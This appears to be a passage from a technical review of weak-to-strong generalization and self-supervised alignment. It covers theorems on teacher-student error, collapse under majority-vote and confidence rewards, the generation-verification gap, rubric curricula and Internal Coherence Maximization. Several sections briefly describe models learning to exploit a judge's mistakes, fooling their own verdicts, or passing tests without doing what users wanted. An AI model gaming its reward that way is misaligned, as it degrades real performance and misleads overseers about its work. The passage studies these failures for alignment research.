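For example, take α = 2 and r = ½, so that 2αR = 2. The error falls fastest at z = ⅓, as n^(−2/3). A teacher with too weak a penalty might have z = 0.8. Its bias shrinks quickly, but its variance falls only as n^(−0.2) and soon dominates its error. A student with z = ⅓ and enough teacher-labelled questions recovers the n^(−2/3) rate. If the teacher's own dataset grows a thousandfold, the teacher's error falls by a factor of 4 and the student's by a factor of 100. At z = 1 the teacher's error stops falling, but a student can still reach the best rate.

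This result is less impressive than it sounds, because the student is correcting the errors of a badly tuned teacher. Wu and colleagues also prove that no student improves on the rate of a teacher with the best settings. The student also has to fit fewer directions than the teacher, which is odd for the stronger model. The improvement comes from removing noise, with one exception. If bias dominates the teacher's error, a student with more features can sometimes reduce that bias too, even when the teacher's labels contained no noise.

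The theorem shows that a good penalty exists, but a developer still has to find it. The right value depends on α and r, so the developer would have to estimate them or tune the penalty by trial and error against correct labels. With unlimited teacher-labelled data, the student's penalty stops mattering. Only its number of features then constrains it, and it needs fewer features than the teacher has.

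### An intermediate number of labels

Zeinalpour and Najafi (2026), in *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, take the penalty away. In their first model, teacher and student are both linear regressions with p coefficients, and both train until they fit their data exactly, choosing the smallest coefficients that do so. The student sees m questions labelled by the teacher, and its coefficients come out as

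β_student = P · β_teacher

where P keeps only the part of the teacher that lies along the m directions spanned by the student's questions. If m is at least p, those questions span every direction, and the student is an exact copy. The imitation limit arrives at a definite point: a student with 400 coefficients needs 400 labels to lose any chance of beating its teacher.

Below that point, the student keeps on average a fraction of each direction, and the fractions add up to m, the number of labels. The fraction is larger for directions in which the questions vary more. The 95% and 30% in the earlier example are such fractions.

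The results assume normally distributed inputs and a teacher trained on noisy true labels, with fewer labels than coefficients. They also assume that how much the inputs vary in each direction follows a power law with an exponent α between 1 and about 2.4. When α is at most 2 and m grows in proportion to p, the student has an advantage at every m below p. When α is above 2, m must also exceed a threshold. In one simulation with 400 coefficients, 200 true labels for the teacher and α = 2.2, the student began to beat its teacher when m reached about 38, and its advantage shrank to nothing as m approached 400. If the inputs varied equally in every direction, no value of m would help, because the student would lose signal and noise in the same proportion.

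So an intermediate number of labels is best in this model, but not in every model. In their second model, Zeinalpour and Najafi let teacher and student have different numbers of random features, so either labels or features can be scarcer for the student. If labels are scarcer, their number has to fall within a bounded range. If features are scarcer, more labels keep helping once the student has passed a threshold, because it has too few features to copy the teacher completely.

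In this second model, the student can outperform the teacher only if it has more features. When labels are unlimited, Wu and colleagues' result requires the student to have fewer features than the teacher. The disagreement seems to arise because the teacher's errors come mainly from noisy labels in one case and from too few features in the other. In both cases, something must stop the student from copying the teacher completely. Large language models have far more parameters than alignment datasets have labels, so in practice the limited number of labels may well be what prevents full copying, and collecting more would weaken that effect.

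### Stopping early

Training time can do the same job. Oliveira and Paquette (2026), in *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory*, give the student unlimited questions and infinitely many features, so it would copy its teacher exactly if training ran to the end. They stop it early. By time t the student has absorbed this share of component i of the teacher:

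1 − e^(−ψᵢt)

where ψᵢ is the speed at which the student learns that component. With speeds of 1 and 0.01, the student has absorbed 99% of the fast component and 5% of the slow one by t = 5. By t = 500 it has more than 99% of both. The teacher here has perfect data but a limited number of features, and the errors that causes sit mostly in the slow components.

If training stops at the right time, the student's error is on the order of the square of the teacher's, on a scale where always answering zero gives an error of 1. A teacher with an error of 0.01 could produce a student with an error of around 0.0001. Under the same formulas, no stopping time can do better than the square.

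The quadratic result holds when the truth has a single level of complexity (one degree of spherical harmonic) and the teacher has enough features to represent it. It also assumes that the formulas match the actual network's behaviour as the number of input dimensions grows. Oliveira and Paquette support this assumption, called Gaussian universality, with simulations but don't prove it.

A truth with several parts is harder, since the student may need to stop at different times for different parts. In one of the paper's examples, the student's error is the teacher's to the power 5/3 instead of 2, which would turn a teacher error of 0.01 into a student error of about 0.0005. If part of the truth is beyond the teacher's capacity, the student may improve on the teacher by only a constant factor no matter when it stops, because it can remove the teacher's noise but can't supply what the teacher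 was unable to represent.

### How far linear models resemble language models

That last limitation would be bad news for self-supervised alignment if it carried over directly, since the hope is that a model already knows things its supervisor doesn't. But the students in these theorems start from zero and learn about the truth only through the teacher, whereas a pretrained language model starts with a great deal of knowledge.

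*What Makes a Strong Model?* defends using linear models. Very wide neural networks train approximately as linear models built on fixed features, and Malladi and colleagues (2023) found that this also roughly describes the fine-tuning of language models. On this view, pretraining determines the features, and the student quickly learns concepts that it represents strongly. A few imperfect labels could then be enough to bring out such a concept before the student learns the supervisor's mistakes. This fits the idea of elicitation fairly well.

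But the theorems assume the order of learning, and most of the favourable ones also assume that the truth lies largely in the components learned fastest. Whether this holds for a concept like "safe medical advice" in a real model is an empirical question. The approximation also gets worse when fine-tuning changes the features. Squared error on a number is very different from judging free text, and none of these models covers reinforcement learning, where the student's own outputs become its next training data.

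The distillation experiments are somewhat reassuring because real language models showed the same rise and fall that the simple models predict. But those students learned to predict text from scratch rather than starting from a pretrained model, so I don't expect the specific thresholds to transfer, though the general shape might.

### Choosing a supervisor by what the student inherits

If the student filters its supervisor's errors, the supervisor's accuracy is the wrong thing to judge it by. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, prove this for squared error and any linear student. In the simplest case, the student can represent some directions and not others, and its error has two parts:

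student's error = ‖truth it cannot represent‖² + ‖supervisor's error it can represent‖²

Training removes any supervisor error that the student cannot represent, however large, but passes on in full any error that it can represent. In one of their examples, the supervisors' average squared error is 5 in two situations, yet the student's error is 3 in one and 6 in the other. The only difference is whether the larger supervisor error lies in a direction that the student can represent.

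Common ways of combining supervisors do not account for this. A developer might pick the most accurate supervisor or weight each by its accuracy. Li and Cai show that such weights can be arbitrarily worse than the best ones, relative to the error that a better choice could have avoided. In a synthetic test, the rank correlation between a supervisor's accuracy and its value to the student was 0.70 when errors were spread evenly over all directions and 0.34 when they had structure. Li and Cai leave open how large the effect is with real supervisors.

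Unlabelled data can't settle the choice. Li and Cai construct two possible truths that are consistent with exactly the same answers from every supervisor, so no amount of agreement checking or trial training can distinguish them. Training on the first supervisor's labels gives the student a squared error 1 unit higher than that supervisor's under one truth and 3 units lower under the other.

A few correct labels can help determine how to weight the supervisors. With m supervisors, this requires estimating at most m − 1 numbers, and the expected error from imperfect weights is proportional to (m − 1)/n, where n is the number of correct labels. For five supervisors, the error is proportional to 4/n, however many features the student has. A hospital that could afford 400 expert labels might do better to use them to choose among its supervisors than to train the student directly, provided that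 some combination of the supervisors is mostly accurate.

When a model labels its own training data, the judge and student share the same features, so the student can represent any mistake that the judge makes consistently. Limited data may still filter out some quirks, as it did for the identical teacher and student in the first model of Zeinalpour and Najafi. But if the judge has a settled belief that ibuprofen is fine with food, the student would probably learn it quickly. More self-labelled pairs would average out the judge's inconsistent verdicts but leave that belief in place (in self-reward training, the number of problems also affects whether training collapses). A less accurate supervisor whose mistakes are unrelated to the model's could help more than another million labels from the model itself.

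## Repeated training on a model's own verdicts

In many self-supervised methods the judge changes during training, because the model trained on one round of verdicts supplies the verdicts for the next. In Yang and colleagues' definition of self-improvement, each round's outputs should yield a stronger training signal for the next. In practice the gains usually shrink after a few rounds, and with reinforcement learning, accuracy often rises and then falls. Much of this seems to come from sharpening, in which training concentrates a model's probability on answers it already favoured.

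### How a majority vote sharpens

He and colleagues derive sharpening for the majority-vote reward, which pays 1 for a response that agrees with the model's most common answer and 0 for any other. They start from a standard form of reinforcement learning, which looks for the model that maximises

average reward − β · KL(new model ‖ current model)

The KL divergence measures how far one set of probabilities is from another, and β sets how heavily the training penalises that distance. If the rewards stay fixed, the best new model's probability for each response is the current probability multiplied by e^(r/β), where r is that response's reward, then rescaled so that all the probabilities add up to 1.

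Under a majority vote, this multiplies every response that gives the majority answer by e^(1/β) and leaves the others alone before the rescaling. If p is the total probability of the majority answer, one update changes it to

p · e^(1/β) / (p · e^(1/β) + 1 − p)

Put another way, each round multiplies the odds on the majority answer by e^(1/β).

Suppose a model answers the warfarin question in its own words, and its answers fall into three groups: ibuprofen is fine with food, avoid it, or ask a doctor first. With β = 1, the probabilities change as follows.

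| Round | Fine with food | Avoid it | Ask a doctor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 40% | 35% | 25% |
| 1 | 64% | 21% | 15% |
| 2 | 83% | 10% | 7% |
| 3 | 93% | 4% | 3% |

The formula does not depend on which answer is correct, so if "avoid it" had started with 40%, it would also have climbed to 93%.

The value β = 1 is only an example. With β = ½, one round would have the same effect as two rounds with β = 1. He et al. used no penalty in their default training runs, and adding a weak one (β = 0.005) delayed the eventual decline by only about 40 steps.

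Actual training takes one small step per round, so p moves only part of the way to the value in the formula. He et al. prove that p still approaches 1 geometrically under two assumptions. One is that every update makes at least some minimum amount of progress. The other, majority stability, is that the most common answer in the sample stays the same throughout training. They checked both on four maths problems, training on each separately with 1,024 sampled answers per step. The majority answer never changed, and its probability, initially between 7% and 15%, rose to at least 98.5% within 50 steps.

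Majority stability matters more, because it determines which answer wins. It is also easier to break in ordinary training, where He and colleagues sampled 8 answers per problem instead of 1,024. If a model is split 55–45 between two answers, the less likely one wins outright in about 26% of samples of 8, compared with fewer than one in 1,000 samples of 1,024. So the theorem describes a model better when one answer is clearly the most likely than when two are close. It also assumes that training on one problem doesn't affect the others.

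He et al. sketch a similar argument for rewards based on confidence. If a response gets a higher reward simply because the model assigns it a higher probability, an update raises that probability further, which preserves or increases the response's advantage in the next round.

### Early gains and later collapse

He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a small open model, on DAPO-17k, a set of about 17,000 maths problems. They trained one copy with the majority vote as the reward and a second copy on the correct answers, then tested both on three sets of competition problems. At first the majority-vote copy did as well as the other one, and sometimes better. Later its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell, which they call collapse.

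To test whether badly chosen settings had caused the decline, the researchers varied the sampling temperature, batch size, KL penalty and number of sampled answers for each of five rewards. Nearly all the settings eventually led to a decline. Even with the most stable choices combined, the model collapsed at around 1,000 steps, or roughly four passes through the data.

Sampling more answers per problem made the model collapse sooner. It collapsed within 180 steps with 32 samples and within 220 steps with 16, but stayed stable for a full pass with 8. A larger sample gives a better estimate of the answer the model gives most often, but it also pushes the model harder towards that answer.

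A developer could stop training before the decline, but the reward is still rising at that point, so the developer can't use it to decide when to stop. That decision requires correct answers to at least some held-out problems.

The five rewards failed in different ways. Accuracy fell slowly under majority voting and under self-certainty, a reward for next-word predictions that are far from uniform. A reward equal to the probability of the whole response produced very short answers, because each added word multiplies the total by a number below 1. At a probability of 0.9 per word, a 10-word reply scores 0.35 and a 100-word reply about 0.00003. The other two rewards average the model's certainty over the length of the response, which removes the preference for short answers. They led to repetition, because a phrase that has already appeared several times is easy to predict and raises the average.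 On the warfarin question, the whole-response reward might favour "It's fine", and the averaged ones might favour a reply that repeats the same sentence about food.

He and colleagues also trained the model on 25 individual problems, one at a time, with a reward for confidence. In 22 cases, the model only became more confident in its initial answer, whether right or wrong. In the other three, its answer changed from wrong to right twice and from right to wrong once. The result seemed to depend on whether the response with the highest reward was usually correct, which can be true even when the model's default answer is wrong.

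### Evidence of more than amplification

Two of their other findings are harder to explain as amplification of existing answers. In one experiment, they trained the model separately on six problems where its most confident response was usually wrong, yet its answers to two unrelated test problems changed from wrong to right. Training had apparently made the model generally more decisive, which helped wherever it already leaned toward the right answer.

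The other finding is that a trained model can score higher than a majority vote of the original model. On 30 problems from a 2024 mathematics competition, a vote over 1,024 samples from Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 50.8%. After training on the same problems without their answers, the model averaged 68.1% with single responses. For a 1.5-billion-parameter version, the two scores were 37.3% and 48.9%. Training that only moved the model towards its initial majority answer on each problem could not have produced these gains.

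Majority stability must have failed here, in a way that helped. For the larger model, the difference is about five of the 30 problems. He and colleagues conclude that the training enabled the model to solve more problems, which seems to conflict with their broader claim that such rewards cannot take a model beyond what it already knows. Both can be true if a majority vote understates what a model knows, so that practice on one problem brings out a method the model can use on another. But 30 problems is a small sample, and it would be useful to see the same result on a larger test.

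### Why more problems can make collapse more likely

He and colleagues also varied the number of distinct problems from 32 to 16,384, always training for 600 steps. The model stayed stable with 128 problems or fewer and collapsed with 512 or more. When they repeated the smaller runs with three random seeds, the model never collapsed with 32 problems and always collapsed with 512.

Training on just 32 problems did not cause a collapse, even when the model's initial majority answer was wrong on almost all of them. The model settled on the wrong answers but still improved on the competition tests. He et al. suggest that a model trained on few problems learns isolated answers without changing its general behaviour much. After 600 steps, the model trained on 32 problems had moved half as far from its starting point (measured by KL divergence) as the one trained on 512.

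So extra examples average out an ordinary supervisor's random errors, but here they seem to do harm, even though the amount of training is the same. The theorem can't explain this because it covers one problem at a time.

Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, offers an explanation based on the parameters that problems share. In the simplest version, a model answers N yes-or-no problems, and its leaning on problem i is

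zᵢ = uᵢ + λv

A positive z means the model leans towards yes, and zero means it is undecided. The term uᵢ affects only problem i, while v shifts every answer in the same direction, and λ sets how strongly. For a set of drug questions, v could be a general tendency to reassure.

Training divides the signal among all N problems, so each uᵢ receives only 1/N of it. Every problem contributes to v, so the signal to v isn't diluted. At first these contributions almost cancel, because some problems lean towards yes and others towards no. But random sampling leaves a small imbalance, which can grow. If the model becomes slightly more reassuring, reassuring answers win a few more majority votes, and the reward then makes the model more reassuring still.

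With three samples per problem, this growth continues as long as the model gives its preferred answers a probability below about 79%. Once it is more confident than that, the shared shift dies away. The outcome is therefore a race between the individual problems, which need to become confident, and the shared shift, which needs to grow large enough to flip answers. More problems slow the first process without slowing the second. Ding derives an approximate limit on the number of problems:

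N_c ≈ ln(1/δ) / (λ² · G)

Here δ is the size of the initial imbalance, and G is smaller for a model that starts out more confident. In a simulation with λ = 0.1 and an initial probability of 62% for the preferred answers, the limit was about 536 problems. Above that limit, the model's agreement with itself rose to 99.9% while its accuracy fell from 80% to 50%, because it ended up giving the same answer to every problem.

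Ding also tested the idea in a small transformer, the kind of network used for language models. Its task was to pick which of two groups of three digits had the larger sum. A version built to cancel any shared shift never collapsed, and adding a shared shift back made it collapse.

The theory was less successful at predicting individual outcomes. Forecasts based on the initial network were right in 71% of cases, no better than always predicting collapse. A bonus for balancing yes and no answers stopped the network from answering everything the same way, but a different shared pattern took over and accuracy still fell to chance. Ding did not test any pretrained language models, so the theory is a plausible but not yet confirmed explanation of what He and colleagues saw. It suggests some easy things to try, such as training on small groups of problems or starting with those on which the model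 is already confident.

### Which models last longer

In experiments by He and colleagues, smaller models stayed stable longer than larger ones. Qwen3-1.7B lasted much longer than Qwen3-4B, and the 3-billion-parameter OctoThinker lasted about 40 steps longer than the 8-billion-parameter version. He and colleagues suggest that larger models fit the errors in their own rewards more readily.

Two pairs of fairly small models are weak evidence for a trend with model size, and other differences between models mattered at least as much. A Qwen model already fine-tuned on worked reasoning stayed stable for the whole run, while its base version collapsed by step 200 and the Llama base model by step 40. The newer Qwen3 models were more stable than Qwen2.5, so a better model of similar size can train longer before collapsing, even if a bigger one does not.

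Ding's theory predicts that models that start out more confident should tolerate more training problems before they collapse. If larger models are more confident, they should last longer, unless training on one problem also affects the others more strongly in a larger model. Neither study measured this. It also matters whether confidence tracks correctness more closely in larger models, because that affects whether their confident answers are worth reinforcing.

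He and colleagues also found that the time to collapse can help a developer choose a base model. Across seven models, those that collapsed later tended to gain more from ordinary training on correct answers. Measuring the time to collapse took less than a fifth of the tokens that full training runs would have used. The test requires correct answers, although they say it doesn't, because they define collapse as the step at which reward accuracy falls below 1%, and reward accuracy is calculated from those answers. A developer without correct answers would need some other sign of collapse.

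### The generation-verification gap

The usual reason to expect that a model can improve itself is that judging an answer is often easier than producing one. The generation-verification gap measures how much better a model is at judging than at producing. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the average quality of the response that a model picks from several of its own, minus the average quality of a single response.

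For a choice between two responses, they show that

gap = μ · ν

where μ is the average difference in quality between the two, and ν is the judge's chance of picking the better one, minus ½. (Pairs that differ more in quality count for more in ν.) Suppose two answers to a drug question typically differ by 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the model picks the better one 80% of the time. The gap is 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12. For a small training update, the expected improvement in quality is proportional to this gap.

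Under the formula, improvement can stop in three ways. The responses may become so similar that they barely differ in quality. The judge may lose the ability to tell good responses from bad ones. Or the model may learn to write responses that exploit the judge's mistakes, which makes ν negative and training harmful. Sharpening directly causes the first, because it makes the responses less varied. In the example, if the typical difference fell from 0.4 to 0.1, the gap would shrink from 0.12 to 0.03 with no change in the judge's skill.

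Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024) studied the gap across several model families in *Mind the Gap*. One variant of the gap grew steadily with pretraining compute, which is encouraging for stronger models. But there was no gap on factual trivia questions, and on Sudoku only the largest models had one, even though checking a completed grid is much easier than filling it in. So a given model may be unable to check a task that is easy to check in principle. When they repeated the cycle of judging and training, the gains stopped after two or three rounds as the answers became less varied.

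In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) invented 150 facts, such as the cure for an imaginary disease, and trained eight open models on paraphrases of them. The models learned to recognise a correct statement before they could produce the answer. When training moved on to unrelated facts, they forgot how to produce the answer before they forgot how to recognise it.

This suggests that a factual gap exists only for moderately familiar facts. With too little exposure a model can neither recall a fact nor verify it, and with enough it can do both. Davidson and colleagues saw the same pattern in commercial models. When asked for the scores of basketball games from around 2013, GPT 5.4 was right half the time, but when asked to check scores, it accepted 80% of correct ones and rejected 88% of incorrect ones. Song and colleagues may have found no gap on trivia because the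 models knew most of those facts either well or not at all.

Davidson and colleagues' most worrying result is that models trained on a new answer to an old question produced the new answer but accepted both as correct. If the guidance on a drug changed, a model could learn to write the new advice while still approving the old. Its verdicts would then barely distinguish between the two, and more rounds of self-training would not correct this. The effect on self-training is an inference, because Davidson and colleagues did not test self-improvement.

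### Small and large models as their own judges

*On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* shows how a model's gains from this training depend on how well it judges. The researchers trained models on puzzles in which the solver must work out who always tells the truth and who always lies. The training puzzles had two or three people, and the test puzzles had up to eight.

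In the most successful method, the model solved a puzzle, judged its solution, and revised the solution if it rejected it. If it then accepted the revision, the two solutions became a training pair that favoured the revision. The researchers compared this with training on pairs chosen using the correct answers. The last column below gives the improvement from the model's own verdicts as a share of the improvement from the correct answers.

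| Model | Before training | Own verdicts | Correct answers | Share achieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 7.8% | 7.8% | 12.5% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 31.0% | 42.2% | 46.6% | 72% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 47.5% | 52.8% | 53.6% | 87% |

The smallest models often revised correct solutions into incorrect ones, so they learned little from their training examples. The 12B model critiqued solutions well enough that self-training came within a point of training with correct answers. This is probably the best evidence that self-training gets more effective with size, although training with correct answers improved this model by only six points, which made that result easier to match.

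More rounds did not close the gap for the 4B model. With a simpler method that omits revision, its accuracy rose from 31.0% to 40.7% in the first round, 43.3% in the second and 44.1% in the third. Using correct answers in the second round instead raised it to 53.2%. So the model still had plenty to learn from the same kind of puzzle, but training on its own verdicts had mostly stopped helping. Its chance of solving a puzzle at least once in 32 attempts barely changed, as one would expect if self-training mainly made it choose more consistently among solutions it could already find.

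Gains were much smaller on a broad mix of reasoning problems, many of which had no automatically checkable answer. The 4B model gained 1.6 percentage points on one mathematics test and 2.9 on a test of problems involving tables. The gains tapered off as the training set grew to 40,000 examples.

This doesn't necessarily contradict the finding that larger models collapse sooner, because the training methods differed. Here the researchers built a fixed set of examples before each round and ran at most three rounds, whereas He et al. let the reward change with the model over hundreds of steps. A larger model could gain more from a few rounds with fixed examples and still deteriorate faster if trained continuously.

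### Checks that do not depend on the model

One response is to judge answers with an external verifier, a check whose result does not depend on the model, such as running a program against tests or putting a proof through a proof checker. For example, finding the integral of a complicated function can be hard, but a computer can quickly check a proposed answer by evaluating it at a few points.

He et al. argue that checks with fixed rules, such as proof checkers, do not get weaker as models improve. A proof checker applies the same rules to every proof, however sophisticated, so a model can't get an invalid step accepted by becoming more confident. A majority vote over the model's own answers, by contrast, changes whenever the model does, so it can end up rewarding whatever the model has drifted towards.

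This argument is strong for formal proofs and somewhat weaker for code. Tests cover only some of the ways a program can go wrong, and a more capable model may find more ways to pass them without doing what the user wanted. In both cases, a person or a model must first translate what the user wants into something the verifier can check. A proof checker can confirm that a theorem follows from its assumptions, but it can't confirm that the theorem expresses what the user wanted.

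In their supporting experiment, He and colleagues trained models on Countdown, a puzzle whose solution is an arithmetic expression equal to a target number. The model proposed an expression and then judged it using a written checklist, so the experiment does not quite test an external verifier. Training on these verdicts worked much better than rewarding confidence. The verdicts became less accurate at around step 200, apparently as the model found ways to fool its own judging, but their accuracy then recovered while the model's true performance kept rising.

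Because the model was the judge, this result is better evidence that an easy checking task helps than that independence does. The result also depended on how well the model followed instructions. The base version of Qwen3-1.7B succeeded with only one of two checklists, while the version trained to follow instructions succeeded with both and went from just above 60% to over 80%.

He and colleagues also propose taking rewards from ordinary text, for instance by rewarding a model for correctly predicting what comes next in a document. Such text is plentiful and does not change when the model does. But this reward measures agreement with what people wrote, including their careless advice.

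### Changing the criteria during training

Motwani and colleagues tried to keep self-training going on tasks with no external verifier. They trained Qwen3-4B to write short stories, with a frozen copy of the original model as the judge. For each prompt, the model in training wrote eight stories. The judge compared them in pairs on a single criterion, such as whether the plot has a clear structure, and each story's reward was the share of comparisons it won.

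Every 100 steps they added another criterion. The newest one always received half the weight, and the earlier ones shared the other half. They chose this interval after training models on one criterion alone. Scores on that criterion kept improving, but the overall quality of the stories peaked at around step 100 and then fell. Adding a criterion at that point gives the model something new to improve before pursuing the old one makes the stories much worse.

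They report that standard self-improvement methods stop improving or collapse within 50 to 250 steps, while theirs kept improving past 1,000. The model also kept most of the variety in its writing. Three professional annotators each compared 500 pairs of stories and preferred the trained model's story 70.5% of the time. The benefit grew with model size. An AI judge preferred the trained model to its own starting version in 54.6% of comparisons at 0.6 billion parameters and 75.2% at 14 billion.

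The method also worked on HealthBench, a test of conversations about health. With 13 general criteria, the model's score improved by 14.6%, compared with 8.3% when the judge applied a fixed rubric. Several medical professionals had validated the scoring criteria for a subset of the test, and on that subset the improvements were 25.4% and 7.5%, respectively.

The frozen judge and the new criteria both help to explain why this design keeps working. Freezing the judge stops drift in the model from changing the model's own reward. That isn't enough by itself, because the fixed-rubric method levelled off within a few hundred steps as the model learned what the judge rewarded. The new criteria seem to prevent this by changing the target before the model can exploit it for long.

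But people wrote those criteria, so the method still adds human guidance during training, even if only a sentence every 100 steps. At that pace, thirteen criteria last 1,300 steps, about as long as the story-writing run that Motwani and colleagues plot, so it is unclear what happens after the last one. The model might level off as it does under any other fixed rubric, and it might also outgrow a judge that never improves. Motwani and colleagues suggest automating the search for new criteria, which would reduce the human contribution but make the criteria depend on a model's judgment.

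### Questions of values

External verifiers are the most durable of these remedies, but they help least with questions of values. Suppose a patient asks whether to keep taking a drug that may prolong their life but makes them miserable. A program could check a proposed dose against a table of safe limits, or look up whether the drug interacts with warfarin, but it could not determine how much a longer life is worth to this patient or how far an assistant should try to influence the choice.

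Developers can use small sets of problems and early stopping for any kind of question. Both limit how far a model drifts, but neither reveals a bias in its verdicts. Stopping at the right time also requires trusted answers for comparison, and people may disagree about those answers on questions about values.

Changing criteria can cover more subjects, since people can write criteria about honesty or respect as easily as about plot. The existing evidence covers only some of these subjects. Many of the health criteria are close to factual, such as whether an answer lists the side effects of a treatment it suggests. Story-writing involves differences of taste, but all three annotators still agreed on 70.8% of the comparisons, well above the 25% expected from random choices. Annotators might agree much less on moral questions that deeply divide people.

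The criteria also have to be interpreted. Under a criterion to respect the patient's wishes, for example, it is unclear whether those include the wish to hear that ibuprofen is fine. In the method of Motwani and colleagues, the frozen model makes this judgment in every comparison. If it interprets "respect" as reassurance, it will reward reassurance for as long as that criterion has any weight. Adding twelve more criteria will correct the mistake only if one of them happens to count against reassurance.

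## Larger models and what they already know

The remedies for repeated training all work with whatever model the developer has. A developer can also start from a larger model, and there is a simple argument that this should help. To predict text well, a model has to track what makes some continuations more likely than others, including whether a proof is valid and whether a reply answers the question. Larger models predict text better, so they should represent concepts such as correctness and helpfulness more sharply. A method that only draws out these concepts should then improve with each better pretrained model, without more human effort.

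*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* gives part of this argument a mathematical form. Suppose a model reads the correct answers to a set of questions one after another. The better it predicts each answer from the earlier ones, the fewer bits it takes to write them all down. Call that number of bits B. A developer has N correct labels and looks for answers that fit those labels while staying easy for the model to predict. With probability 1 − δ, the accuracy of the result is at least

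1 − √((4B + 2 log₂ e + 2 log₂(1/δ)) / N)

With 10,000 labels and δ = 0.05, this guarantees about 60% accuracy when B is 400, and about 80% if a better model lowers B to 100. The guarantee covers the worst case, so it doesn't predict typical performance. It also requires the N correct labels. The paper only conjectures that a developer can drop them and rely on what the model learned in pretraining, as a self-supervised method does.

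### How Internal Coherence Maximization works

Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), the method of Wen and colleagues, depends on the model's existing concepts about as directly as a method can. It starts with a base model and a set of unlabelled claims, and searches for the true/false labels with the highest score:

U(D) = α · P(D) − I(D)

D is the set of labelled claims, and P(D) is their mutual predictability. To calculate P(D), the developer hides one label at a time, shows the model all the other labelled claims in its prompt, and adds up the logarithms of the probabilities the model gives the hidden labels. I(D) counts contradictions between labels, and α sets how much predictability matters relative to contradictions.

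A model might have to label answers to two questions, whether a patient on warfarin may take ibuprofen and whether the same patient may take aspirin for a headache. Each question has two conflicting answers, "yes, with food" and "no, because of the bleeding risk", so there are four claims to label. When the labels are correct, the model might give each one a probability of 0.9. When all four claims are labeled true, the pattern is even easier to predict, and the model might give each label a probability of 0.95.

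| Labelling | P(D) | I(D) | U(D) with α = 1 | U(D) with α = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct (two true, two false) | −0.42 | 0 | −0.42 | −21.1 |
| All four true | −0.21 | 4 | −4.21 | −14.3 |

Labelling every claim true creates two contradictions, one per question. I(D) is a double sum over pairs of claims, so it counts each contradiction twice. With α = 1, the penalty is more than enough to make the correct labelling score higher than this one.

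But Wen and colleagues started with α = 50 and sometimes lowered it to 20 or 30. In this example, "all true" wins at each of those values, because the penalty is too small next to the gain in predictability. They did find that maximising the score alone left many contradictions, so their search also removes contradictions directly:

1. Give random labels to a few claims, usually eight.
2. Pick another claim, favouring unlabelled ones that share a question with a labelled one. The search can also return to a claim it has already labelled.
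3. Give the claim whichever label the model finds most likely in view of the others.
4. If the new label contradicts an old one, compare all the consistent ways of labelling the two claims and choose the one with the highest score. A correct new label can therefore overturn an incorrect old one.
5. Keep the change if the total score rises. If the score falls by d, keep the change with probability e^(−d/T), where T starts at 10 and shrinks as the search goes on.

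The last step lets the search escape a poor set of early labels. With α = 50, adding a label to which the model gives a probability of 0.9 lowers the score by 5.3 points, unless the label makes the others easier to predict. The search would accept a drop of that size 59% of the time at the first step and about 5% of the time by the hundredth. A large α can therefore stall the search, which is why Wen and colleagues sometimes reduced it. On average the search took two to four steps per claim. When they deliberately made all the starting labels wrong, accuracy on one test fell only moderately.

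Like the other self-supervised signals, this score doesn't depend on which labels are true. The optimistic case therefore holds only if the true labelling is more predictable to larger models than the alternatives.

### Results at two model sizes

Wen and colleagues tested this on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. They labelled 2,560 training claims with ICM and compared the results with those from correct labels. With Llama 3.1 8B, ICM fell moderately short of correct labels. With the 70B model, the two were about equal (90.9% against 92.0%). The 8B model did nearly as well with ICM as with correct labels when judging solutions to school mathematics problems (77.0% against 78.1%), so its shortfall on TruthfulQA was specific to that task.

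Results from two model sizes can't show whether a third, larger model would continue the rise, level off or do worse. ICM also depends on in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt, and this ability doesn't always grow with size. *Convergent Emergence of In-Context Learning Across Modalities* (2026) measured how much better models do when each example input comes with its own output than when the outputs are shuffled. The benefit grew in the Qwen3 language models up to 8B and then levelled off at 14B. In Evo2, a family of models trained on DNA, it was greatest at 7B and smaller at 40B. A test of only two Evo2 models could therefore suggest that size helps or that it hurts, depending on which two were chosen.

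In early 2026, Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues pointed out in *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques* that the consistency rule for TruthfulQA uses the correct labels. Under this rule, two answers to the same question must get the same label whenever their true labels match. For example, London, Rome and Moscow are all wrong answers to a question about the biggest European city that isn't a capital, so the model must label all three true or all three false. A model that is sure about Rome then gets the other two right without needing to know anything about them. A larger model is probably sure about at least one answer more often, so this leak of the correct labels may account for some of the improvement from 8B to 70B.

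Wen and colleagues also compared two Anthropic models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and the more capable Claude 4 Sonnet. They used ICM to train reward models from each and tested them on RewardBench, which checks whether a reward model prefers the better of two responses. With 512 self-labelled pairs, average accuracy was 0.63 for Haiku and 0.74 for Sonnet. With 5,000 pairs, it was 0.69 for Haiku and 0.79 for Sonnet.

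With 5,000 pairs each, ICM slightly beat high-quality human labels on Haiku but lost to them on Sonnet. Much of ICM's deficit on Sonnet seems to come from two difficult parts of the test, where most of the reward models were close to guessing but the Sonnet model trained on human labels reached 0.66. So the method became more accurate with the stronger model but lost its advantage over human labels. Wen and colleagues still expect ICM to beat human labels once models have broadly superhuman abilities at the tasks. They may be right, but the results from these two models don't show this.

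They then used the Sonnet reward model to train a chat assistant by reinforcement learning, over 250,000 episodes of mathematics, coding and instruction-following. They trained a second assistant with a reward model based on human labels. The two scored about the same on average. The self-supervised assistant did better on chat and safety but worse on mathematics and code, where Wen and colleagues suspect that the human labels were especially good. It also learned up to 2.5 times as fast on chat tasks. This is an impressive result for a method that uses no human preference labels, although the scores came from a production reward model based on Claude 4 Opus, which was presumably trained partly on such labels.

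### More models, and questions of opinion

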